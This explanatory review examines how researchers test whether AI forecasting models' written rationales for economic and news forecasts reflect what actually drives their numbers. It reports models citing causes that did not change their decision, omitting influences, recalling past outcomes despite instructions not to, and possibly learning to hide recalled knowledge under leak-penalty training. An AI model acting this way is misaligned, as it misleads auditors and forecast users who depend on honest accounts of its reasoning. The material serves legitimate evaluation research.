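| | Forecast moves | Forecast stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Rationale had cited petrol** | The stated reason mattered | The stated reason may have been decoration |
| **Rationale had not cited petrol** | Petrol had an undisclosed influence | Petrol probably didn't matter |

The right-hand column can mislead if another article in the prompt mentions pump prices. The model then still has the information, and the forecast may stay at 3.2% even though it depends on petrol prices. The auditor would have to remove both mentions.

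Changing the figure, as the test of GPT-3.5's reactions to different prices did, is often more informative than deleting it. If petrol's annual rate has risen by 10 points instead of 5, a forecast that really uses the 4% weight should rise from 3.2% to 3.4%.

### Removing one article at a time

In July 2026, Sarfati and colleagues published the most detailed test of this kind on a forecasting model. They work for Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, and Eternis, which makes the model they tested. That model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than the leading chatbots. It answered questions about general news, such as where a court would hold a hearing. The prompt usually contained five news articles, and the model gave a short answer with a probability that the answer was right.

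For 354 questions, the team removed one article at a time from the prompt and averaged the probabilities from three answers to each version. It also reran the original prompts in the same way as a baseline.

Measuring the change in the reasoning was harder, because the model words its trace differently every time. The team scored the similarity of two traces by averaging their overlap in words and in sequences of characters. It then compared traces from the full prompt with one another and with traces from the shortened prompt. If the full-prompt traces have an average similarity of 0.40 to one another and 0.35 to the shortened-prompt traces, removing the article has changed the reasoning by 0.05. A result of zero or below means the text changed no more than it does by chance.

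Across 1,303 article removals, changes in the probability and changes in the reasoning text had a rank correlation of only 0.215, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rose together perfectly. The probability moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning did not change beyond its usual variation, so a reader comparing the two traces would have had little sign that the missing article mattered.

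The 23% is a rough figure, though, and could be too high or too low. Five points is a low threshold for an average of three answers. If single answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation of 5 points, about 22% of removals would pass the threshold by chance, compared with the 35% that did. When a forecast moves by chance, there is no influence for the model to report in its reasoning, so these cases would make the model look less faithful than it is.

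On the other hand, a removal that had no effect on the text would score below zero only about half the time, so the test probably missed some unchanged traces. Word overlap is also a crude measure of meaning. "Petrol will push inflation up" and "petrol will push inflation down" score as nearly identical, while a harmless rewording can look like a change in reasoning. Renumbering the remaining articles could also alter a trace that cites them by number.

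The test also measures the model's confidence in its answer, not the answer. If the model switched from one court to another with 60% confidence both times, the test would record no change. An audit of inflation forecasts would avoid this by measuring the change in the forecast.

### Adding a false article

Sarfati and colleagues also did the reverse and inserted one misleading article into the prompts for 489 questions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace cited the article and whether it accepted the article's claims. The forecasting model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, mentioned it but resisted it on 14.7%, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 12 questions (2.5%).

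This result looks much better than the ablation result, but the two tests measure different things. The injection test checks only whether a trace mentions the injected article, and a question passed if any of its three traces did. An injected article that makes a new and surprising claim is also easy to mention. A genuine article may matter because it confirms two others, and a trace that reports the fact they share would read much the same if that article were removed.

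The model was therefore honest about a source it should not have trusted. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, found the same pattern in much stronger models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20. They used 183 questions about shares and 308 from prediction markets, which covered sport, politics and economic releases. They placed one false news article among the material the model read and compared the forecast with one made without it:

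| | Share questions | Prediction-market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing forecasts that switched to the false article's side | 82% | 74% |
| Opposing forecasts that switched without the article | 17% | 5% |
| Decisions that changed after a false article | 64% | 52% |
| Decisions that changed after a genuine article | 22% | 17% |

For questions about economic releases, 83% of the opposing forecasts switched. This is some of the most direct evidence on economic forecasting, but it comes from only 80 questions.

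Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the models tested, labeled the rationales, and one of the researchers spot-checked the labels. When the system searched once and made one forecast, the false event was the stated reason for 95% of the forecasts. In copies of two larger systems that combine several forecasts, the shares were 77% and 80%. Only 4% to 6% of the rationales contained any doubt about whether the event had happened. The rationales mostly pass the faithfulness test because they name what moved the forecast, but they are unsound because the event was invented.

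But a rationale that names a real influence can still exaggerate it. In the simplest system, 95% of the rationales relied on the false event, but the decision changed in only 60% of cases. So in at least 35% of cases, the model cited the event as the reason for its decision even though it had made the same decision without the event. The event may still have affected the size of the forecast, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the direction depended on it.

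The study also found that the rationales could fail to support the forecasts, because the doubt they expressed had no visible effect on the numbers. When the models read two false articles that pointed in opposite directions, 83% of the rationales mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 hedged on the direction. The typical forecast was nearly twice as large as it had been with neither article.

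Accuracy scores would not have revealed any of this. On the share questions, the models predicted the right direction 48% of the time without the false article and 52% with it, a difference within the margin of error. The articles suggested the right direction about half the time, so they happened to improve about as many forecasts as they spoiled.

### Answering without reasoning

Another test is to remove the reasoning trace. Sarfati and colleagues gave a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the Eternis model a reasoning section that was already closed and empty, so the model had to answer at once. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times normally, then compared the answers.

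The forced answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% of questions in two sets from Al Jazeera. The model's stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy on the main set by 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the correct answer only 4% of the time and to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

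The model doesn't always give the same answer when it reasons through a question again. In a separate test of the 8-billion-parameter version, between 30% and 66% of its reasoned answers matched its most common answer, depending on how much randomness the team allowed. At 67%, the forced answer therefore matched the usual answer about as well as another round of reasoning might have.

So the trace was often unnecessary, but an unnecessary trace can still be faithful. An economist who sees that petrol has jumped may think "about 3.2%" at once and then do the sum, and petrol would be the true reason for both the guess and the calculation. To find out whether the trace contains the right evidence, an auditor still has to change the evidence.

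Researchers call this test "early answering". *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes three others that also alter the trace:

- Insert an error, such as a petrol weight of 8%, and see whether the forecast follows it.
- Reword the trace without changing its meaning, which should leave the forecast alone.
- Replace the trace with meaningless filler. If the forecast survives, the content of the reasoning was not needed.

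How faithful the stated reasoning is probably depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to reach the answer, and "performative" when the model had already settled on one. This suggests that the reasoning for a nowcast that involves a calculation, like GPT-5's GDP forecast, may be more faithful than the reasoning for a judgement about next year's unemployment. Nobody has yet compared the two directly.

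### Do larger models explain themselves better?

The Eternis models are small, and stronger models might give more faithful explanations, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also covers experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which researchers put a hint about the answer into the prompt. Models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. For a forecasting model, the equivalent hint would be a news page that includes the consensus.

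Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a different test and reached a more favourable conclusion. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an outsider predict what the model will do when the facts change. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most involved a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign.

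The procedure had four steps. A model answered one case and explained its answer. Another model saw the case and the answer, and predicted what the first model would answer in a second case that differed in one or two details. It then predicted again with the explanation in view. Finally, the team checked both predictions against the first model's real answer to the second case. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

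score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Explanations that add nothing score zero, and misleading ones score below zero.

All 18 models scored above zero, from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation was also more useful than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is good evidence that explanations contain some information specific to the model that produced them. The conclusion was the same when the team used reasoning traces instead.

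Still, even the best explanations achieved only slightly more than a third of the possible improvement. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases (7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5), all five predicting models were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

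The smallest open models did worst, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size, and longer reasoning helped little. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a newer or larger forecasting model gives more faithful reasons. The test would be easy to adapt to economic forecasts. If the rationale for the 3.2% forecast is faithful, someone who has read it should be better at guessing what the model will forecast if petrol prices fall.

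### Reading the model's internal state

All these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. With an open model, researchers can also examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A *probe* is a small program trained to estimate something from these numbers without altering the model. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to estimate whether a forecast would be correct.

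Their main probe gave much better calibrated probabilities than the model did. When the model stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and at about 75% it was right only 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 points for the model's stated confidence and 4.4 for the probe. But the probe was no better than the model's stated confidence at telling correct forecasts from wrong ones.

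The team then used a similar probe to check the reasoning. They measured how much the probe's estimate changed when an article was removed or a misleading one was added, and compared this with the change in the model's stated probability. The two changes had a rank correlation of 0.565 and were in the same direction in 83.6% of cases. In the 107 cases where the forecast changed but the text did not, they were in the same direction 78.5% of the time.

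Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a "lie detector", which overstates what it does. The probe estimates confidence in the answer, and so does the model's stated probability, so the two should be correlated. The comparison with the text's correlation of 0.215 is also uneven, because the higher figure includes the misleading articles and the lower one doesn't. Most importantly, the probe can't identify which article caused a change. The team knew which article mattered because they had removed it themselves.

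The probe shows that the information was available inside the model even when it was missing from the text. It could also help an auditor decide which rationales to check more closely, such as one where the probe estimates a 45% chance of a correct answer but the model's stated confidence is 80%.

### A scan of fourteen economic forecasts

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, tried to identify the economic ideas behind a forecast. They asked Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, whether each of many *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2000 to 2021 would raise or lower fourteen variables, including inflation, employment, GDP growth and interest rates.

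Single activations are hard to interpret because each one is involved in many ideas. The team therefore used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The team selected 7,278 features that responded to economic text and sorted them into 46 topics, such as inflation, monetary policy and unemployment.

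To measure what a feature contributed to a forecast, the team multiplied how active it was by how much a small increase in its activity would change the answer:

contribution = activity × effect of one extra unit on log(chance of "increase" ÷ chance of "decrease")

Suppose a monetary-policy feature has an activity of 2, and each unit of activity lowers the log odds of "increase" by 0.1. The feature's contribution is −0.2, which cuts the odds of "increase" by about 18%. The team added up these contributions over all the words in an article, then averaged them by topic and month. Many of the results made economic sense. For example, corporate finance topics made up 61% of the total for forecasts of business investment.

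In a separate prompt, the team asked Gemma to choose the relevant topics from a list and give them weights that added up to 100. The team then compared the topics Gemma chose with the topics that contributed to its forecasts. The two were significantly correlated for ten of the fourteen variables. The exceptions were state and local government spending, housing investment, the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills and the yield on top-rated corporate bonds.

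This is better described as partial agreement than as the "stark disconnect" in the paper's summary. With 46 topics, a correlation of only about 0.3 is enough to count as "significant". The comparison also uses averages over two decades, so Gemma could name the right topics overall but the wrong ones for a particular article. The scan is itself an estimate, since it covers a small part of the model's features and its labels depend on how the team sorted them. A mismatch could therefore come from a poor self-report or a poor scan.

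The study's most useful case for an auditor is Gemma's mistaken prediction that the housing crisis would raise the interest rate on Treasury bills. Its rationale was that nervous investors would rush to buy the bills, "increasing demand and pushing up their rates". But higher demand raises a bill's price and so lowers its interest rate. When Chen and colleagues amplified the feature most closely linked to quantitative easing (large-scale bond purchases by a central bank), Gemma predicted that the rate would fall, with the rationale that central banks cut rates in a crisis. Over the 2008 crisis as a whole, the same change brought its forecasts close to those of professional economists.

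The intervention changed both the forecast and the rationale, an effect that reading the rationale or finding a correlation could not have established. But it doesn't prove that Gemma's original mistake came from neglecting the central bank, because the researchers already knew which way rates had gone and picked a feature that would push the model towards the accepted explanation.

Internal evidence can therefore supplement an audit of the text, mainly by revealing influences that the text omits and letting researchers test them. It can't replace the audit, because somebody still has to judge whether those influences make economic sense. Collecting it also requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors don't have for GPT-5 or Claude, though they can still change the prompt and see whether the forecast changes.

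### Is an unfaithful rationale still worth checking?

Some readers may not care how the model reached its number, because an argument can be good regardless of who wrote it or why. Lawyers and economists often find their best reasons after choosing a side. A correct petrol calculation supports the 3.2% forecast even if the model copied the number first. Likewise, a reader with a textbook could have rejected the Treasury-bill rationale without any scan.

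This reply holds for soundness and support, which don't depend on where the argument came from. It works best for nowcasts, which can be mostly arithmetic, and is weaker for longer forecasts, where a fluent model could probably defend 2.9% as easily as 3.2%. If the model produced the number before the rationale, the rationale is likely to leave out evidence against it. An auditor can test for this by asking the model to argue for 2.9% and comparing the two arguments. If they are equally convincing, the original rationale gives little reason to prefer 3.2%.

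A reader also can't infer from a sound argument how the forecast will respond to news. Suppose petrol prices fall back the next day. A reader who believed the rationale would expect the forecast to return to about 3.0%. But if the model is copying the consensus, its forecast will stay at 3.2% until the news site updates its page. The same problem arises when the model has recalled a past outcome from its training and written a rationale to fit. A central bank can check whether today's argument for 3.2% holds up without knowing whether the rationale is faithful, but it needs a faithful rationale if it plans to use the model every month.

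## Can tests on past data make a model's reasoning look better than it is?

Recalled outcomes are most misleading in backtests, because the forecast is accurate and the rationale only has to explain something that happened. Such a rationale is usually easy to produce, since most economic figures can support more than one story. In mid-November 2008, the latest US figures showed annual growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and a Federal Reserve interest rate of 1%. An economist could have argued that weak growth would pull inflation down, or that low interest rates would keep it high. A model trained on later text that describes the deep recession that followed can forecast lower inflation and emphasise the weak growth.

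The model's rationale would pass on soundness and support, and its accuracy score would be excellent. But the audit would show only that the model can produce an argument for a known result, not that it would have picked the right argument in 2008. Human raters might miss the problem because they also know about the recession.

### Telling the model to ignore the future

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested whether the usual instruction not to use later information works. They told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, a threshold that splits past quarters about evenly. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before the 2010 cutoff and 98.0% for quarters after it. For quarters after October 2023, when its training data ended, it was right only 40% of the time. The 40% is rough because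 there were few such quarters, but no economist forecasts growth with 98% accuracy, which suggests the model was recalling the earlier results.

The instruction fails because a prompt can't change what training has already stored in the model. Even a lower score wouldn't have proved that the instruction worked, because the model could have been imitating a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove formally that once a model has seen the outcome, any forecast it gives could come from either skill or recall. Failing to extract a memory doesn't show that the model lacks it, because a different prompt might bring it out.

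Models remember some economic series better than others. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for US figures going back to the Second World War. It recalled unemployment and inflation closely but missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP and industrial production. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o recalled GDP growth much better, so the results may depend on the model or the prompt.

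Claude's GDP figures blended the first official release with later revisions, whichever one the researchers asked for. The next quarter's figure also appeared to influence its answers, even when they told it not to use later information. And for a typical past date, there was a good chance that Claude wrongly believed some major economic figure had already been published.

An auditor can look for these traces. If a rationale dated April 2010 starts from a growth figure that matches only a revision published years later, the model has probably used later knowledge. But this check misses later knowledge that affected the forecast but doesn't appear in the rationale.

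### The same economy, dated 2030

Accuracy alone can't prove a leak, because a good model should forecast well. Eliseev and Seleznev, economists at the Bank of Russia, avoid this problem by giving a model the same figures under two different dates. One prompt is dated 15 May 2005. The other is dated 15 February 2030 and presents the same growth, inflation and interest rates as if they were the latest. Both prompts forbid using knowledge from after 15 May 2002. A model that followed this instruction would have only the supplied figures to use for either year, so its forecasts should be the same.

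The researchers tested Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 on three US variables (the Fed's interest rate, inflation and growth) at 80 dates from 2005 to 2025. They collected 100 forecasts from each prompt and measured the gap between the two sets:

D = the largest difference, over all values x, between the shares of forecasts at or below x

If 90% of the real-date forecasts put the interest rate at or below 1% and only 40% of the fake-date forecasts do, D is at least 0.5. Shuffling the forecasts between the two sets 10,000 times showed how often chance would produce a gap as large. The smallest probability this method can give is 0.0001, and multiplying by 80 to allow for the number of dates gives 0.008. Every model reached that minimum for every variable, so none passed.

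The gaps were widest around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Eliseev and Seleznev also read a sample of the explanations. These mostly treated the figures as the start of a recession when the models were given the real date of November 2008, but put more emphasis on inflation when the same figures were dated 2030. DeepSeek's recession argument often mentioned no forbidden event, and the researchers found it hard to fault until they compared it with the 2030 version.

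Failing this test doesn't prove that a model used the outcome, though. The cutoff was three years before the forecast date, and Kimi-K2 often broke it by citing rate cuts and financial stress from the years in between, which a forecaster in November 2008 would have known about.

Eliseev and Seleznev therefore ran another version with the cutoff moved up to the forecast date, and all three models failed that version too. In this version, though, a model may legitimately draw on information about the banking crisis when the date is 2008, but it has no such background for 2030. The researchers call this *context bias*. It also makes backtests misleading, because a model forecasting the real future lacks that background unless someone supplies it.

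Direct evidence of recall was rare in the explanations. In a forecast dated 15 August 2008, when oil had only just begun to fall from its July peak, Qwen3's argument relied on "the sharp drop in oil and commodity prices in late 2008 and early 2009".

The models might also react to the year 2030 itself, so the researchers compared forecasts across different future dates. These forecasts varied, and Qwen3's growth forecasts changed with the month, but in most cases the differences were much smaller than those between real and fake dates. For the figures from February 2025, the two kinds of difference were about equally large. The evidence is therefore strongest for the crisis years and weaker for some quieter ones.

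### ChatGPT's inflation forecasts in real time

Some early backtests looked promising. *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (Faria e Castro and Leibovici, 2024) used Google's PaLM to forecast US inflation for 2019 to 2023. PaLM's errors were smaller than those of the *Survey of Professional Forecasters* in most years and at almost all horizons.

Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, a San Francisco Fed working paper, checked whether this kind of performance carries over to a live test. Every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, they asked GPT-4 Turbo, without internet access, for inflation in the current month and each of the next twelve. They later asked almost the same question with simulated dates from January 2019 to April 2024. They took April 2023 as the end of the model's training data, though OpenAI has also given December 2023.

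The results for the current month, compared with the Cleveland Fed's nowcast, were:

| | Simulated, to April 2023 | Simulated, from May 2023 | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's average squared error | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.080 |
| Cleveland Fed's average squared error | 0.098 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| ChatGPT's error ÷ Cleveland Fed's | 2.2 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| ChatGPT wrong about direction | 24% | 67% | 54% |
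| Cleveland Fed wrong about direction | 18% | 8% | 15% |

ChatGPT's error was smallest in the live test, but inflation was also much steadier then. The ratio is a better measure, and by that measure ChatGPT did far worse against the same competitor after its training data ended. Its live forecasts for the following year were also stale, starting at about the same level and following nearly the same path regardless of when ChatGPT made them.

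The team also found a number that ChatGPT appears to have recalled. In simulated forecasts dated May 2021 for inflation a year later, it answered 8.6% in 17.5% of cases. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the real figure for May 2022 was 8.53%. Most answers for that month were different, so an auditor who looked at only one or two could easily have missed the leak.

Losing remembered outcomes explains only part of the decline. Without internet access, GPT-4 Turbo also lacked the latest inflation figures and petrol prices, whereas the Cleveland Fed updates its nowcast daily. When Alam and colleagues added ten search results to the prompt, the forecasts moved more but did not necessarily improve. But GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and GPT-5, which could search, tied with the consensus in live tests by Zhao and colleagues. The *ChatMacro* result is therefore better evidence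 against simulated dates than against language models in general.

ChatGPT also had to name its sources, and it typically listed plausible ones: the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Fed, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Alam and colleagues found no significant correlation between the sources it cited and the forecasts it gave. The model had no internet access, so it couldn't have consulted those sources when it made the forecasts.

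### Explaining the 2021 inflation surge afterwards

Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, studied models' reasoning as well as their forecasts. US inflation averaged 6.9% in 2021 (as an annualised monthly rate), far above what professional forecasters had expected. Stevanović had Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o forecast that year's inflation as if the date were January, April, July or October 2021. Some prompts described an economist who remembered the oil embargo and high inflation of the 1970s, some described one whose career began in the mid-2000s, and others gave no history. Every prompt included the data available at the time and stated that the model knew nothing of later events.

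In January, the "experienced" economist forecast 3.9% inflation on average and the "young" one 2.4%. In April, they forecast 5.3% and 3.6%. Stevanović concludes that experience of the 1970s leads to higher inflation forecasts, even when that experience exists only in a prompt.

Stevanović then used word lists to compare the rationales. One measure takes the number of worried words, such as "overheating", per 1,000 words and subtracts the number of reassuring ones, such as "modest". It rose from −2.8 in January to +4.7 in July for the experienced economist but stayed negative for the young one. The experienced economist's rationales also referred to the 1970s two to three times as often as the young one's.

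These counts are weak evidence about reasoning. The list of 1970s references includes "1973", "OPEC", "stagflation" and "Volcker" (the Fed chairman who brought inflation down), and all four appear in the experienced economist's prompt. The model could score highly just by repeating the prompt. The list of uncertain words includes "may", and Stevanović converted the texts to lower case before counting, so a forecast for the month of May could count as a sign of uncertainty.

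Stevanović presents the counts as a description of the text, not as evidence of how the models reached their numbers. The paper also reproduces the models' own accounts of their methods. ChatGPT wrote that it had produced the numbers and the narrative together, and that the explanation justified and organised the forecast. These accounts are further rationales, and nobody has tested whether they match how the models produced their forecasts. Stevanović warns that they are not "transparent windows into the models' internal computational mechanisms".

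Both models had almost certainly read about the 2021 surge in training. Stevanović's answer is to look only at the difference between the two economists:

difference in forecasts = effect of experience + (leak for experienced − leak for young)

If hindsight raises both forecasts by the same amount, the term in brackets is zero and the leak cancels out. The main threat to this assumption, which Stevanović acknowledges, is that the experienced economist's prompt might elicit more hindsight, because articles about 2021 often mention the 1970s.

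One of Stevanović's replies is that recall would not easily explain why the gap narrowed from 1.7 points in April to 0.4 in October. But the October prompt already contained the real figures for nine of the twelve months, and both economists had to use them. For the three months still to forecast, the gap was about 1.5 points, as large as in January. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from including months in the average that were no longer forecasts.

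The prompt may also have introduced hindsight. Every version of it told the models to consider government spending, loose monetary policy, supply disruptions and rising energy prices. All of these were public knowledge in January 2021, but a researcher who selects them later knows they turned out to matter.

Other evidence supports Stevanović's explanation. The version without a history always gave forecasts between the other two. In a real household survey from February 2021, the median respondent over 60 expected inflation of 4.0%, compared with 3.0% for those under 40. The effect of experience may well be real, but this experiment can't establish its size. Running the same prompts on a future year would remove the doubt about recall.

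### Dating the knowledge behind each claim

Reading whole explanations for signs of hindsight is slow and easy to get wrong. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, describe a procedure for checking one claim at a time:

1. A model splits the rationale into separate claims and sorts them into nine types. Definitions are always safe, for example, and statements of the outcome are always leaks.
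2. For most other claims, the system finds the earliest date on which the public could have known them, using a web search if the date given looks doubtful. Any date after the cutoff is a leak.
3. The forecasting model sees different subsets of the claims and makes a new forecast from each. A claim's influence is the average change in the forecast when it joins a subset (its Shapley value).
4. The leak rate is the influence of the leaked claims divided by the influence of all claims.

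Suppose three claims have influences of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and only the most influential one is a leak. The leak rate is 0.10 ÷ 0.20, or 50%, although two of the three claims are not leaks.

The search matters because models can give false dates. One question, dated 1 September 2018, was whether regulators would punish Elon Musk for a tweet about Tesla. Qwen3.5 cited a settlement and dated it to late August, but it happened on 29 September. The leak rate was 46%.

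The researchers tested three models on 1,942 questions about events that the models could have read about in training. When the models were only instructed to respect the cutoff, the average leak rates were 5.2% for Qwen3.5, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On questions settled after training ended, the rates were 0.6% or less, so the method rarely detects a leak when the models have nothing to recall.

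Web search made the problem worse, even when limited to pages from before the cutoff. The rates on the older questions rose to 13.1%, 8.9% and 4.7%. Web pages can carry the wrong date, and their owners can edit them later. An auditor therefore can't rely on a search engine's date filter to keep later information out of a backtest.

Removing leaked claims can also show how much of a model's apparent skill depended on them. In one task, Qwen3.5 had to rank shares as of December 2019, before anyone knew about the pandemic, by their returns over the next six months. Random guessing averages 0.5 on the scale used. Qwen3.5 scored 0.70 with the instruction alone and 0.61 with search and claim checking, so about half of its advantage over guessing disappeared. On Supreme Court cases, where earlier rulings are a good guide, the score hardly changed.

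The leak rate covers only the text the model writes. DeepSeek's recession argument from 2008 could have a leak rate of zero if every fact in it was public by then, even if information about the outcome influenced which facts the model selected. So a low leak rate doesn't show that a backtest is sound, though a high one is good evidence against it. The influence measure has a similar weakness, because the model still contains information about the outcome when it forecasts from a subset of claims.

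### Masked data, dated models and live tests

Masking removes names and dates to keep the model from telling which outcome to recall, but models are good at guessing what was removed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the company's name and all numbers, places and dates from a transcript of a call with investors, then gave it to GPT-4o. The model still identified Ethan Allen, a furniture company, and the first quarter of 2018. It also named the company every time they gave it a masked transcript from Apple, Meta or Microsoft.

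Masking an economy may be even harder, because a distinctive combination of growth, inflation and interest rates can be enough to identify the period. Removing those figures would leave little to forecast from, so the auditor couldn't tell whether a poor result came from weak reasoning or missing information.

A safer approach is to train a separate model for each period, using only text from before the cutoff. If the text is dated correctly, the model can't have memorized later outcomes. But training is expensive, and according to Eliseev and Seleznev, the existing models of this kind are several orders of magnitude smaller than current ones. Backtesting such a small model provides little evidence about the reasoning of GPT-5 or Claude.

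Another option is to train an existing model to use only evidence from before a cutoff date. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) proposes a method in which the model writes several answers to the same question and lists dated evidence for each. If any answer uses evidence from after the cutoff (a leak), every answer in the group is scored only on avoiding leaks, with a reward of 1 for no leaks, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two. Accuracy is rewarded only when none of the answers has a leak. On share rankings, athletes' salaries and court cases, this method reduced leak rates from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

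This remedy could backfire in an audit of reasoning. The training penalises leaks that appear in the text and then rewards correct answers about past events, so a model could avoid the penalty and earn the reward by using its memory without mentioning it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues make the same objection to training models to forget, because the answers alone can't show whether a model has forgotten something or learned to hide it. Zhang and Stadie report that performance held steady even on tasks that are hard to predict from earlier evidence, but hidden recall could produce the same result.

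Live tests avoid all of these problems, but they require waiting for outcomes. Testing on past months that came after training ended is quicker, and in *ChatMacro* it would have given the same warning as the live test. But developers don't always state clearly when training ended, so the model's release date is a safer starting point than its advertised cutoff. A few months of data also aren't enough to distinguish skill from luck.

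Past data are still useful for checks whose answer doesn't depend on what happened next, such as whether a model correctly copied a figure from a table or converted an annual growth rate into a quarterly one. GPT-5's mistake in its GDP forecast would have been a mistake in any year. But a model that already knows what happened can correctly decide whether weak growth matters more than high inflation without using any judgement, so an auditor should test that decision on forecasts made before the outcome exists.

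## Do better reasons go with more accurate forecasts?

If a forecaster's reasons matter, forecasts with better rationales should be more accurate. The largest test of this idea used human forecasters. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 55,463 forecasts with written rationales from a tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The yes-or-no questions covered world politics, security and economics. The median rationale was only 35 words long.

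### Sixty patterns in human rationales

The team described 60 patterns of reasoning and recorded in advance how each should relate to accuracy. The patterns included statistical reasoning, such as checking how often similar events had happened, and simplification bias, or treating a complicated situation as a simple one. GPT-4o read each question, probability and rationale, then marked every pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). A statistical procedure combined the marks into a single score, using weights learned from other rationales.

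Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of the rationales and statistical reasoning in only 19%. On a question about petrol and inflation, for example, most of these forecasters would have explained why prices should rise, but few would have asked how often inflation had risen that fast before.

For single forecasts, the team measured accuracy against the crowd, meaning the median of the last 11 forecasts from different people:

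accuracy = crowd's squared error − forecaster's squared error

If the crowd says 60%, the forecaster says 80% and the event happens, the result is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 in the forecaster's favour. For forecasters, the team averaged a similar measure over a whole season. The correlations with accuracy were:

| | Single forecasts | Forecasters over a season |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the 60 patterns | 0.19 | 0.51 |
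| Older text-analysis software | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Length of the rationale | Below 0.01 | 0.24 |

A correlation of 0.19 means that the score accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy, so it is a weak guide to the accuracy of any one forecast. Much of the rest is luck, because an event correctly given a 10% chance still happens one time in ten, and the forecast then looks bad. Averaging over a season removes much of this luck, and the score then accounts for about a quarter of the variation. A forecaster's past accuracy was a better guide than the score when the team had it. In a smaller sample of people who took part in consecutive seasons, the correlation with the next season's accuracy was 0.70 for past accuracy and 0.55 for the score.

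The score was also much better at identifying bad forecasts than good ones. When the team sorted individual forecasts into nine equal groups by score, the lowest group's squared error was 0.13 higher than the crowd's, and the third-lowest group's was 0.04 higher. Accuracy hardly improved above that group, so forecasts with excellent rationales were little more accurate than those with average ones. Extreme confidence and a one-sided choice of evidence were among the strongest warning signs of a bad forecast.

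Other forecasters in the tournament rated 5,190 rationales for usefulness, and their ratings correlated at 0.62 with length but only 0.07 with accuracy. GPT-4o's scores for the same rationales correlated at 0.23 with accuracy. GPT-4o had an advantage, though, because it saw the forecast probabilities and the human raters did not. The probability alone can show that a forecast is risky, as when a forecaster says 99% and the crowd says 60%.

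GPT-4o might also have known how questions from 2011 to 2015 turned out. Karvetski and colleagues checked this with 42,809 rationales for questions that closed in summer 2025, after the model's training data ended. The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters. Human ratings did slightly better than the score on single forecasts here (0.19), which weakens the case for replacing human readers based on the tournament data.

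None of the 60 patterns tests soundness. GPT-4o had no official tables to check the rationales against, so it would probably have given the petrol rationale the same marks if the weight had been 4% instead of the correct 2%. One pattern, whether the forecast and the rationale agree, is close to a test of support, and it had the largest positive weight in the score. But nearly every rationale showed at least some agreement. The results are also correlations. Careful people may write better rationales and make better forecasts without one causing the other.

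### What is known about models

Nobody appears to have measured whether language models' economic forecasts are more accurate when the reasons given for them are better. Zhao and colleagues come closest, since they scored GPT-5's nowcasts and collected its rationales. But most of the scored nowcasts predate the rationales, and the team did not test whether nowcasts with better rationales had smaller errors.

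The rationales also cover only three months and about 47 releases. If the link between better reasons and accuracy were as strong as it is in single human forecasts, a study would need about 215 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At one independent forecast per release, collecting that many would take about 14 months.

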